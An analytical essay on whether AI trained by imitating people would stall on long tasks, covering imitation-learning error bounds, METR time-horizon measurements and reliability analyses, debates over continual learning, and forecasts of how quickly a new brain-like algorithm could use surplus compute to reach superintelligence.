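Even without outside noise, long tasks are hard for a learner that has seen only an expert's work. The expert rarely gets into bad situations, so the records hardly show how to get out of them. Once the learner makes a mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation and likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that puts a limit on the damage. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, then over a task of T steps

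extra mistakes ≤ T² × ε

The limit grows with the square of T because an error can occur at any of the T steps, and a single error can spoil all the steps that remain. At one error per 10,000 steps, a task of 100 steps has at most one extra mistake, and a task of 1,000 steps has at most 100. These are worst-case limits, but mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, an expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner got into, and the learner trains on the old records and the corrections together. After enough rounds, the limit becomes

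extra cost ≤ u × T × ε, plus a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5 and the error rate is again one in 10,000, the main term is 0.05 for 100 steps and 0.5 for 1,000, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task. But u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, u may grow with T, and the advantage would then disappear.

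Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the process mixes quickly under the expert's behaviour, meaning that its past soon stops affecting its current state. If the effect of a mistake halves with every step, u is on the order of 2. If it fades by only 1% per step, u is on the order of 100. The effect of a coding mistake may fade within minutes because a test exposes it, while a poor choice of research question can waste months.

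DAgger also needs the expert to be available throughout training. A leading researcher would have to study projects that an imitator had half finished, perhaps badly, and say what to do next. Spare compute can produce more of these projects, but it can't give the researcher more time to review them.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a much better guarantee for plain copying. They studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to whatever the expert did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then

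shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n

R is the largest total reward the task can give, N is the number of candidate behaviours the learner considers, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task isn't a term in the guarantee, but R and the shortfall both grow with it if every step earns a reward. R stays the same however long the task is if only the final result counts.

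The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, both pass through the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. So a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere in a recorded run will also rarely depart from what the expert would do in its own runs.

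The result assumes realizability, meaning that one of the N candidates matches the expert. It also assumes that N does not grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same weights at every step. The guarantee is weaker when the expert doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, which is true of people. The table shows how the number of demonstrations has to grow with task length to keep the total shortfall fixed.

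| Method | If every step counts | If only the final result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, by the bound of Ross and Bagnell | With the square of the length | In proportion to the length |
| DAgger, if mistakes are easy to recover from | In proportion to the length | In proportion to the length |
| Foster and colleagues, consistent expert | In proportion to the length | No growth |
| Foster and colleagues, varying expert | With the square of the length | No growth |

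When an expert's actions vary in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length, or only in proportion to length if mistakes are easy to recover from. If only the final result counts, the number doesn't grow with length, but halving the imitator's shortfall from the expert takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

"No growth" refers to the number of demonstrations, but longer demonstrations still take longer to record. Suppose the logarithm in the formula is 100 and R is 1. Getting within ten percentage points of the expert's success rate then takes 8,000 demonstrations, which means about 1,300 hours of recording for a ten-minute task and 4,000 years for a six-month project. 8,000 ordinary researchers could record one project each in six months, but the 20 best would need 200 years to record the same number. These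 numbers aren't a forecast, because a large network has far more candidate behaviours than this example allows. But even under the most favourable guarantee, there would be too few long recordings of people with rare skills.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained experts by reinforcement learning, then trained imitators on the experts' complete records. The imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result. These records contained no interruptions from outside, so the experiments show that errors need not compound when realizability roughly holds, whereas Kosoy's argument is about records for which it does not hold.

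### How far AI's time horizons have grown

METR's measurements so far show no slowdown in AI's progress as tasks have got longer. If length were a severe limit, progress should have slowed. METR mainly measures the 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that length here means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can run unattended.

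In METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 table put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours, or some 180 times as long, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest usable figure is the one for Opus 4.6.

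These models got there through reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning lets a model practise in situations that its own mistakes have created, but the feedback comes from a test instead of an expert. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones had repeated actions that didn't work. Models still struggled when they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback. The growth in time horizons is good evidence that imitation followed by reinforcement learning can get past the lengths at which pure imitation might stall, though it doesn't show where pure imitation would have stalled.

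METR's tasks are also short and tidy compared with research. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the current set of 228 tasks, all of which a program can score. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings of people doing the work and used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the flat stretch can't explain the growth in time horizons since 2025.

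Sixteen hours is two working days. A month of skilled work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a month of work in about 14 months and to a year of work in 28 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a month of work in about two years and a year of work in about four. If a plateau began when the horizon was two days, the imitators would need people, or some other way of organising the work, to keep a long project coherent.

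### Does the failure rate stay constant?

A horizon at 50% says little about reliability, which matters when a project consists of many tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model might fail at a constant rate for every minute the work would take a person. Its success would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

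chance of success = 0.5 raised to the power (task length ÷ 50% horizon)

If a model fails at a constant rate over the length of a task, its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 and 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, and it would fail 6% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. METR estimates that it fails 20% of them.

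Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks than its record on short ones suggests. It finished about half of four-and-a-half-hour tasks and 80% of 27-minute ones. If the longer tasks each consisted of ten independent 27-minute tasks that all had to succeed, the model would finish only about 11% of them (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because a model that has understood the problem is unlikely to fail later. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an essay of February 2026, the philosopher withdrew his earlier hypothesis in favour of this one. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with an additional shape parameter, k:

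chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI and were about 0.37 for people. With these values, the ratio between the two horizons would be 0.15 for AI and 0.05 for people, so the measured ratio of 0.09 lies in between. Ord was puzzled that the full fit nevertheless gave Opus 4.5 a k typical of AI, and thought the data for a single model might be too noisy to settle the matter.

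But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same numbers even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose a third of the tasks have a half-life of 24 minutes and the rest have one of 700 minutes. The model then succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as Opus 4.5 did. Ord noted this possibility in his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a stronger result, that no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

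The same problem affects comparisons with people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have a 0.4% chance of success on twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, and that would be an important ability for an imitator to lack. Or the data may combine very able people with less able ones.

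Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish the explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, two successes are as hard as one success at a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose results clearly showed a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate, which is what compounding errors would produce. In the newer release, nine of ten models showed signs of a rising rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

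The test requires several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, for example that attempts at the same task are independent. Even a clear result could mean that long tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, rather than that errors compound. To distinguish these explanations, METR would have to test models on the same task at several lengths.

For the plateau, the low ratio mainly shows that a model with a long 50% horizon can still be an unreliable assistant on shorter work. Spare compute can help if somebody can check each piece. A model that succeeds at 27-minute tasks 80% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 99.2% of the time. With three attempts at each task, it would complete a chain of ten 92% of the time, instead of 11% with one attempt at each. But real attempts are less independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the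 sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% if the runs were independent. A model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so retries would help much less than in this calculation. They help least in a research programme whose only test comes after months of work.

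## Continual learning, and the compute ready for a new algorithm

People keep learning on the job, but a language model's weights normally stay the same while it works. Anything it learns during a session has to fit into its context, the text it can read at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless the model saves notes.

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation cannot teach a model to learn continually the way people do. If he is right, a company could copy a researcher as she is today, and perhaps as she would be after a month of studying an existing textbook. It could not copy the process that would make her a leading expert in a new field over the next ten years.

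### A copy that stops learning

One of Byrnes's examples is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout from reward. It begins with random weights, changes them as it plays, and gets better over a million steps. Suppose a transformer learns to predict every move in that run, and its trainers then freeze its weights and let it continue playing. The original program could keep improving over the next ten million moves and find tricks that nobody had shown it, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

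The original improved through a long series of weight changes, each building on earlier ones. With frozen weights, the copy would have to produce the same effect using only its activations, the temporary values a network computes as it reads. A learner with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning rule from the record and run it, but a transformer can approximate that rule only as closely as some setting of its weights allows. Realizability may therefore hold for a person's mind on a given day but fail for how that mind changes over the years.

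One reader argued that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D steps of this kind of learning in one pass, however long its context is. A model with 100 layers could carry out about 100 steps, while the Breakout program took a million. The reader attributed this limit to the transformer design rather than to imitation itself, because a network with a large memory that it rewrites as it reads could in principle run a learning algorithm it had observed. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle, but he doubted that training would ever find such a network, or that it would run without wasting an enormous amount of compute.

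Another reader built a tiny network with that kind of memory, and it learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The records it learned from were 50 steps long, and it was still learning correctly at step 100. But that method only requires storing how often each machine has been tried and how much each has paid, which takes far less memory than the weights of a network that plays Breakout.

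Byrnes also proposed a stricter test using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero would train only until it reached a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A transformer would then be trained on the complete history of AlphaZero's improvement, frozen, and prompted to continue that history. It would pass if its play reached 3500. A player rated 3500 scores about 99.7% of the points against one rated 2500, so the transformer would have to discover a great deal of chess that is not in that history. Byrnes is confident that it would fail.

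One critic replied that a language model could do AlphaZero's work in text. In the critic's Go example, the model writes out a position with an estimated value for each point, then the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, and corrects its first estimates. All this fits into 200,000 tokens. But the model also updates its weights on the corrected estimates. Byrnes did not object to that, because his claim is about models with fixed weights.

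According to some studies, frozen networks have already learned how to learn by watching another program learn. Byrnes thinks the networks probably saw the other program's later, better play and copied the winning strategy. He compares this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then beating the same opponent in two. A fair experiment would cut off the record before the other program finishes learning and check whether the network goes on to surpass that program. He knew of no convincing result of that kind.

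An imitator doing AI research could produce a 3500-rated chess player by writing and running a learning program. The test is whether the imitator's own understanding can grow in the same way.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

In Byrnes's other test, which is closer to research, a language model is trained on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with everything that depends on linear algebra removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer them or develop the subject further.

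A sentence in such a textbook usually connects one unfamiliar concept to another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student learns these ideas over weeks, and her brain changes as she does, so matrices are familiar by the time she reaches eigenvectors. A model with fixed weights has to interpret the whole chain every time it produces a token.

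Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out an unfamiliar concept from its definition. In one pass, it can work through a chain of ten concepts. If the course contains a chain of thirty, it can't work out the last twenty in that pass.

One AI researcher answered that written notes remove this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the model can work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and use that explanation later. If a good note let the model grasp a matrix in one layer instead of ten, it would have nine more layers for the reasoning that follows.

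Byrnes sees the model's notes as equivalent to more textbook material. The textbooks already contain clear explanations, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never encountered a matrix. A student who could send her notes back to herself before the course would still need weeks to learn from them.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ran the closest experiment to this one so far. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They showed such models a few examples of Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on web text. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function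 that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

The result supports Byrnes's prediction only weakly, because the models were small, poor scans had garbled much of their training text, and the models were given examples but no textbook. Levine and colleagues also found that performance improved slowly but steadily with model size. They estimated that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would be a better test.

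### Whether reward could teach it, and whether research needs it

The researcher who defended notes agreed that today's models are bad at continual learning, and was unsure that predicting text would ever make them good at it. Reinforcement learning might, by rewarding a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, noticing when it has not understood something, and looking for a better explanation. Longer training tasks would reward these behaviors more, because a model can do a short task with what it already knows but may have to learn something to finish a long one. The researcher expected the process to be messy and very inefficient, but a large compute overhang would make that inefficiency less of an obstacle.

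His other reply matters more for the length of the plateau. AI research may not require building a field as deep as linear algebra. Statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and he thought someone who knows those concepts could easily find many improvements. An imitator that has learned the concepts from human text could find them with very little new understanding.

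Byrnes explains the success of language models on long programming tasks in much the same way. He compares them to a person who has read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night. That person could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. If so, longer time horizons are evidence of how much a model can achieve without continual learning, not of continual learning itself.

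The reply is stronger for research that improves existing methods than for the search for a new algorithm, which may require new concepts.

A company could also move what its models learn into their weights by retraining them every few months on records of their work. One participant pointed to a quicker method from early 2026, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes doubts that any such method would let a closed group of language models invent useful new concepts and absorb them, but he offered no proof and said that time would tell.

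### What models learned from experience in 2026

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much a system benefits from its earlier work. In one of their six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned is now wrong. The researchers ran each system with its accumulated experience and again from a fresh start on every question, and calculated

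gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points still available. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had an average gain of 25.4%. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them.

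Models gained less when they had to rely on notes than when they kept their whole history. GPT-5.4's gain fell from 20.1% to 7.8%, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 25.4% to 18.2%. This is a problem for long projects, because a model can't keep years of history in its context. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens of thought per working day, a million-token context would be full in about four working days.

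Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on machine learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Five AI agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, while the other started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the time, the best solutions from the versions that kept their files and conversation were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

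Experience clearly improved the final results of only one agent, Sonnet 4.6, by 7.6 points. The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did very slightly worse with experience. Experience mostly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues corrected for how early and how good that first solution was, the advantage disappeared for all five agents.

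They also had agents write down what they learned from one series of forecasting problems, then gave later sessions either those notes or notes from unrelated work. Relevant notes didn't reliably improve the final results. One set of very specific notes led Sonnet to settle on a weaker kind of model. The series were too short to show what an agent would learn in a year, but the results don't support the idea that written notes are already a good substitute for learning.

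Other tests give low scores that are harder to interpret. In *CL-bench* (2026), models have to use new knowledge found only in the context, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of 1,899 tasks. OpenAI has released several stronger models since. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets professional assignments in five levels, each building on the last. The best system completed all five in 23.3% of cases. A system could fail this exam because it didn't learn from the earlier levels or because the later ones were too hard.

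Such scores can also rise quickly. Asawa and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how well a system acquires skills within a new environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These skills are specific to one environment, so the result doesn't settle the argument about linear algebra, but it makes low scores from early 2026 a poor guide to what models can learn now.

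None of the experiments by Asawa, Qin and their colleagues let a model change its weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's overview of the field, suggests that updating weights has become easier. Training a small network on a new task used to destroy much of what it had learned. Larger networks, especially those already trained on a lot of text, forget much less. They are still poor at cumulative learning, in which learning each subject makes the next one easier. The overview leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and regular retraining would be enough or whether a more fundamental change is needed. It also points out that a model may reach new insights without learning as efficiently as a person.

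So the 2026 results fit Byrnes's view that models learn little within their context, but they don't test the stronger claim that language models can't learn continually by any practical method.

### A successor that fits on one chip

Byrnes expects someone to invent an algorithm that learns continually and works much like the human brain. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about as much compute as one consumer gaming chip supplies, even for training. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022.

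GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about two months to do this, and a million would take less than a minute if the work could be divided that finely. If Byrnes is right, the overhang for this algorithm is already enormous, and more data centres would add to it.

The surplus compute would be mainly in training. According to Epoch AI's figures, one H100 running GPT-5 already does the work of about five people, so a brain-like AI might not need less compute to run than an imitation-based one. But each copy could keep learning after it reached the level of the people around it.

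Byrnes also guesses that once the new algorithm does anything impressive enough to look like a path to general intelligence, getting to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years. He estimates that superintelligence will arrive within two years of those first impressive results, and thinks a single training run might be enough to reach it.

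He gives several reasons:

- The human cortex seems to use much the same learning method throughout, and the genome that specifies the brain is small. One brain design was enough for farming, science and rockets, so the essential algorithm should be fairly simple.
- An algorithm that doesn't copy people gets no human knowledge for free. It has to work its way up to human level, and whatever takes it that far should take it further, as happened with AlphaZero.
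- Developers could then make it larger and faster, run many copies, and merge what the copies learned.
- If they get stuck on a detail, they can consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance. He thinks the rise to superintelligence would be fast even if nobody put more effort into AI research and the AI did nothing to improve itself.

The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but it's weaker evidence about how soon engineers could turn an unimpressive version into a superhuman one. Evolution improves a design in small steps, each of which usually has to be useful, so the brain's method may combine twenty separate inventions that people would have to make one at a time. Another reader replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine part by part may see nothing move until they add the last part. Neither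 comparison shows how many parts the brain's algorithm has.

### How long it takes to cross the human range

A critic argued in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a new algorithm would first appear in a weak and inefficient form. Developers would run it on huge clusters, perhaps combined with language models, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to progress from the level of ordinary players to surpassing the best.

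Byrnes compared today's language models to the older Go programs, and his brain-like algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. The critic thought this analogy supported his own view, because it implied that language models would do a substantial share of human work before the new algorithm arrived. The new algorithm would then need a year or two and a vast amount of compute to beat the best people.

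The history of Go partly supports both of them. The field took decades to surpass the best human players, but by the critic's own reading, one training run of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between its 15th and 40th hours. Most of those decades went into finding a good method and waiting for the hardware to run it. If data centres built for imitators already supply the hardware, the successor could skip much of that wait.

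How much it could skip depends on how much extra compute it needs to cross the human range. From the Go results, the critic estimated that getting from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general he expected slower progress, with each tenfold increase in compute raising a system's ability by only 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the 5.5 standard deviations he had in mind would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

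Suppose the first version to match a skilled person trains on 1,000 H100s. If superintelligence takes 300 times as much compute, a company with a million chips can start training it immediately. If it takes 40,000 times as much, the company needs 40 million chips, twice as many as existed in May 2026 by You's count. It would then have to wait for more hardware or better software, even though it started with an overhang.

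### A new algorithm within three to five years?

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. The essayist Scott Alexander argued for a shorter wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He gave a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer would come within three years, and the same chance that one as big as deep learning would come within five years.

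He relied on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a years have passed since the last such advance, a common version of the rule gives

chance of waiting more than t further years = a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so a was 9. The chance of waiting more than three further years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so the chance of an advance within three years is 25%. Alexander dated modern deep learning to 2010, which made a 16, and correctly calculated the chance of an advance within five years as about 24%.

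The rule assumes that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances, and uses no other information about the field. Other simple rules give quite different answers. On Alexander's own list, the last advance of this size before deep learning was in 1967. There have been two in the 59 years since then. If they arrive at a steady rate, the chance of another is 10% within three years and 16% within five. If we count only from 2010 and include deep learning itself, the chances are 31% and 46%. His 25% is reasonable, but the history isn't enough to establish it precisely.

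Alexander thinks that the growing number of AI researchers will make the next advance come sooner than the rule implies, and the labour of imitators would add to this. But an advance as big as the transformer might not get AI past human level. If only half of such advances would, the chance that the next one comes within three years and ends the plateau falls to about 12%. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay put the chance of human-level general AI within a decade at around 20% if current progress fizzled out.

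Spare compute should help with the search too. The same discussion includes a rough estimate that a human lifetime of thinking amounts to 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000. A company with a million H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform that many every 12 or 13 minutes, or about 42,000 times a year. Researchers could then test a new idea for a brain-like learner at full scale many times, though they would still have to come up with the idea.

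Alexander also expects little delay between the discovery of a successor algorithm and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. The compute they already have is the overhang for the new algorithm. This is a good argument if the algorithm runs well on the chips that companies bought for language models, but it is weaker if they have moved to chips designed around transformers, or if a brain-like network spends most of its time moving data between distant parts of the machine.

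He adds that companies have little reason to gamble on a new approach while language models keep improving. When progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. The plateau would then be very short, but only if a workable proposal already exists and somebody recognises it. Byrnes thinks people have been looking for the brain's algorithm for decades without success.

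### A short plateau and a long one

In an invented example, a company has a million chips when the first human-level imitator arrives, and its supply doubles every year. When somebody discovers the better algorithm, reaching superintelligence with it requires 32 million chips. After that, better software halves the requirement every year. The final training run takes three months.

If the discovery comes after five years, the company already has the 32 million chips it needs, and the final rise takes only those three months. If it comes after one year, the company has two million chips, a sixteenth of what it needs. Each year its chip count doubles and the requirement halves, so the gap shrinks by a factor of four a year and closes in two years. The final rise then takes two years and three months.

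The table compares this with an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, which needs only ten chips. In this example, its final rise takes six months because the developers still have some research to do.

| | Plateau of one year | Plateau of five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the time of the discovery | 2 million | 32 million |
| Final rise, if the algorithm needs 32 million chips | 2 years 3 months | 3 months |
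| Whole interval | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 3 months |
| Final rise, if the algorithm needs ten chips | 6 months | 6 months |
| Whole interval | 1 year 6 months | 5 years 6 months |

Suppose people working alone would need the five years, and a large number of imitators would cut the search to one. With the algorithm that needs 32 million chips, saving four years of searching shortens the interval by only two years, because the company has had less time to build. The imitators could recover some of the other two years by helping to improve the software.

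If the algorithm needs ten chips, the interval shortens by the full four years. The data centres do not affect the final rise in that case, because ten chips were available all along. They matter only because they run the imitators that speed up the search for the algorithm, and Byrnes doubts that the imitators would speed it up much. He expects language models to help researchers find it about as much as search engines and programming tools have helped them so far.
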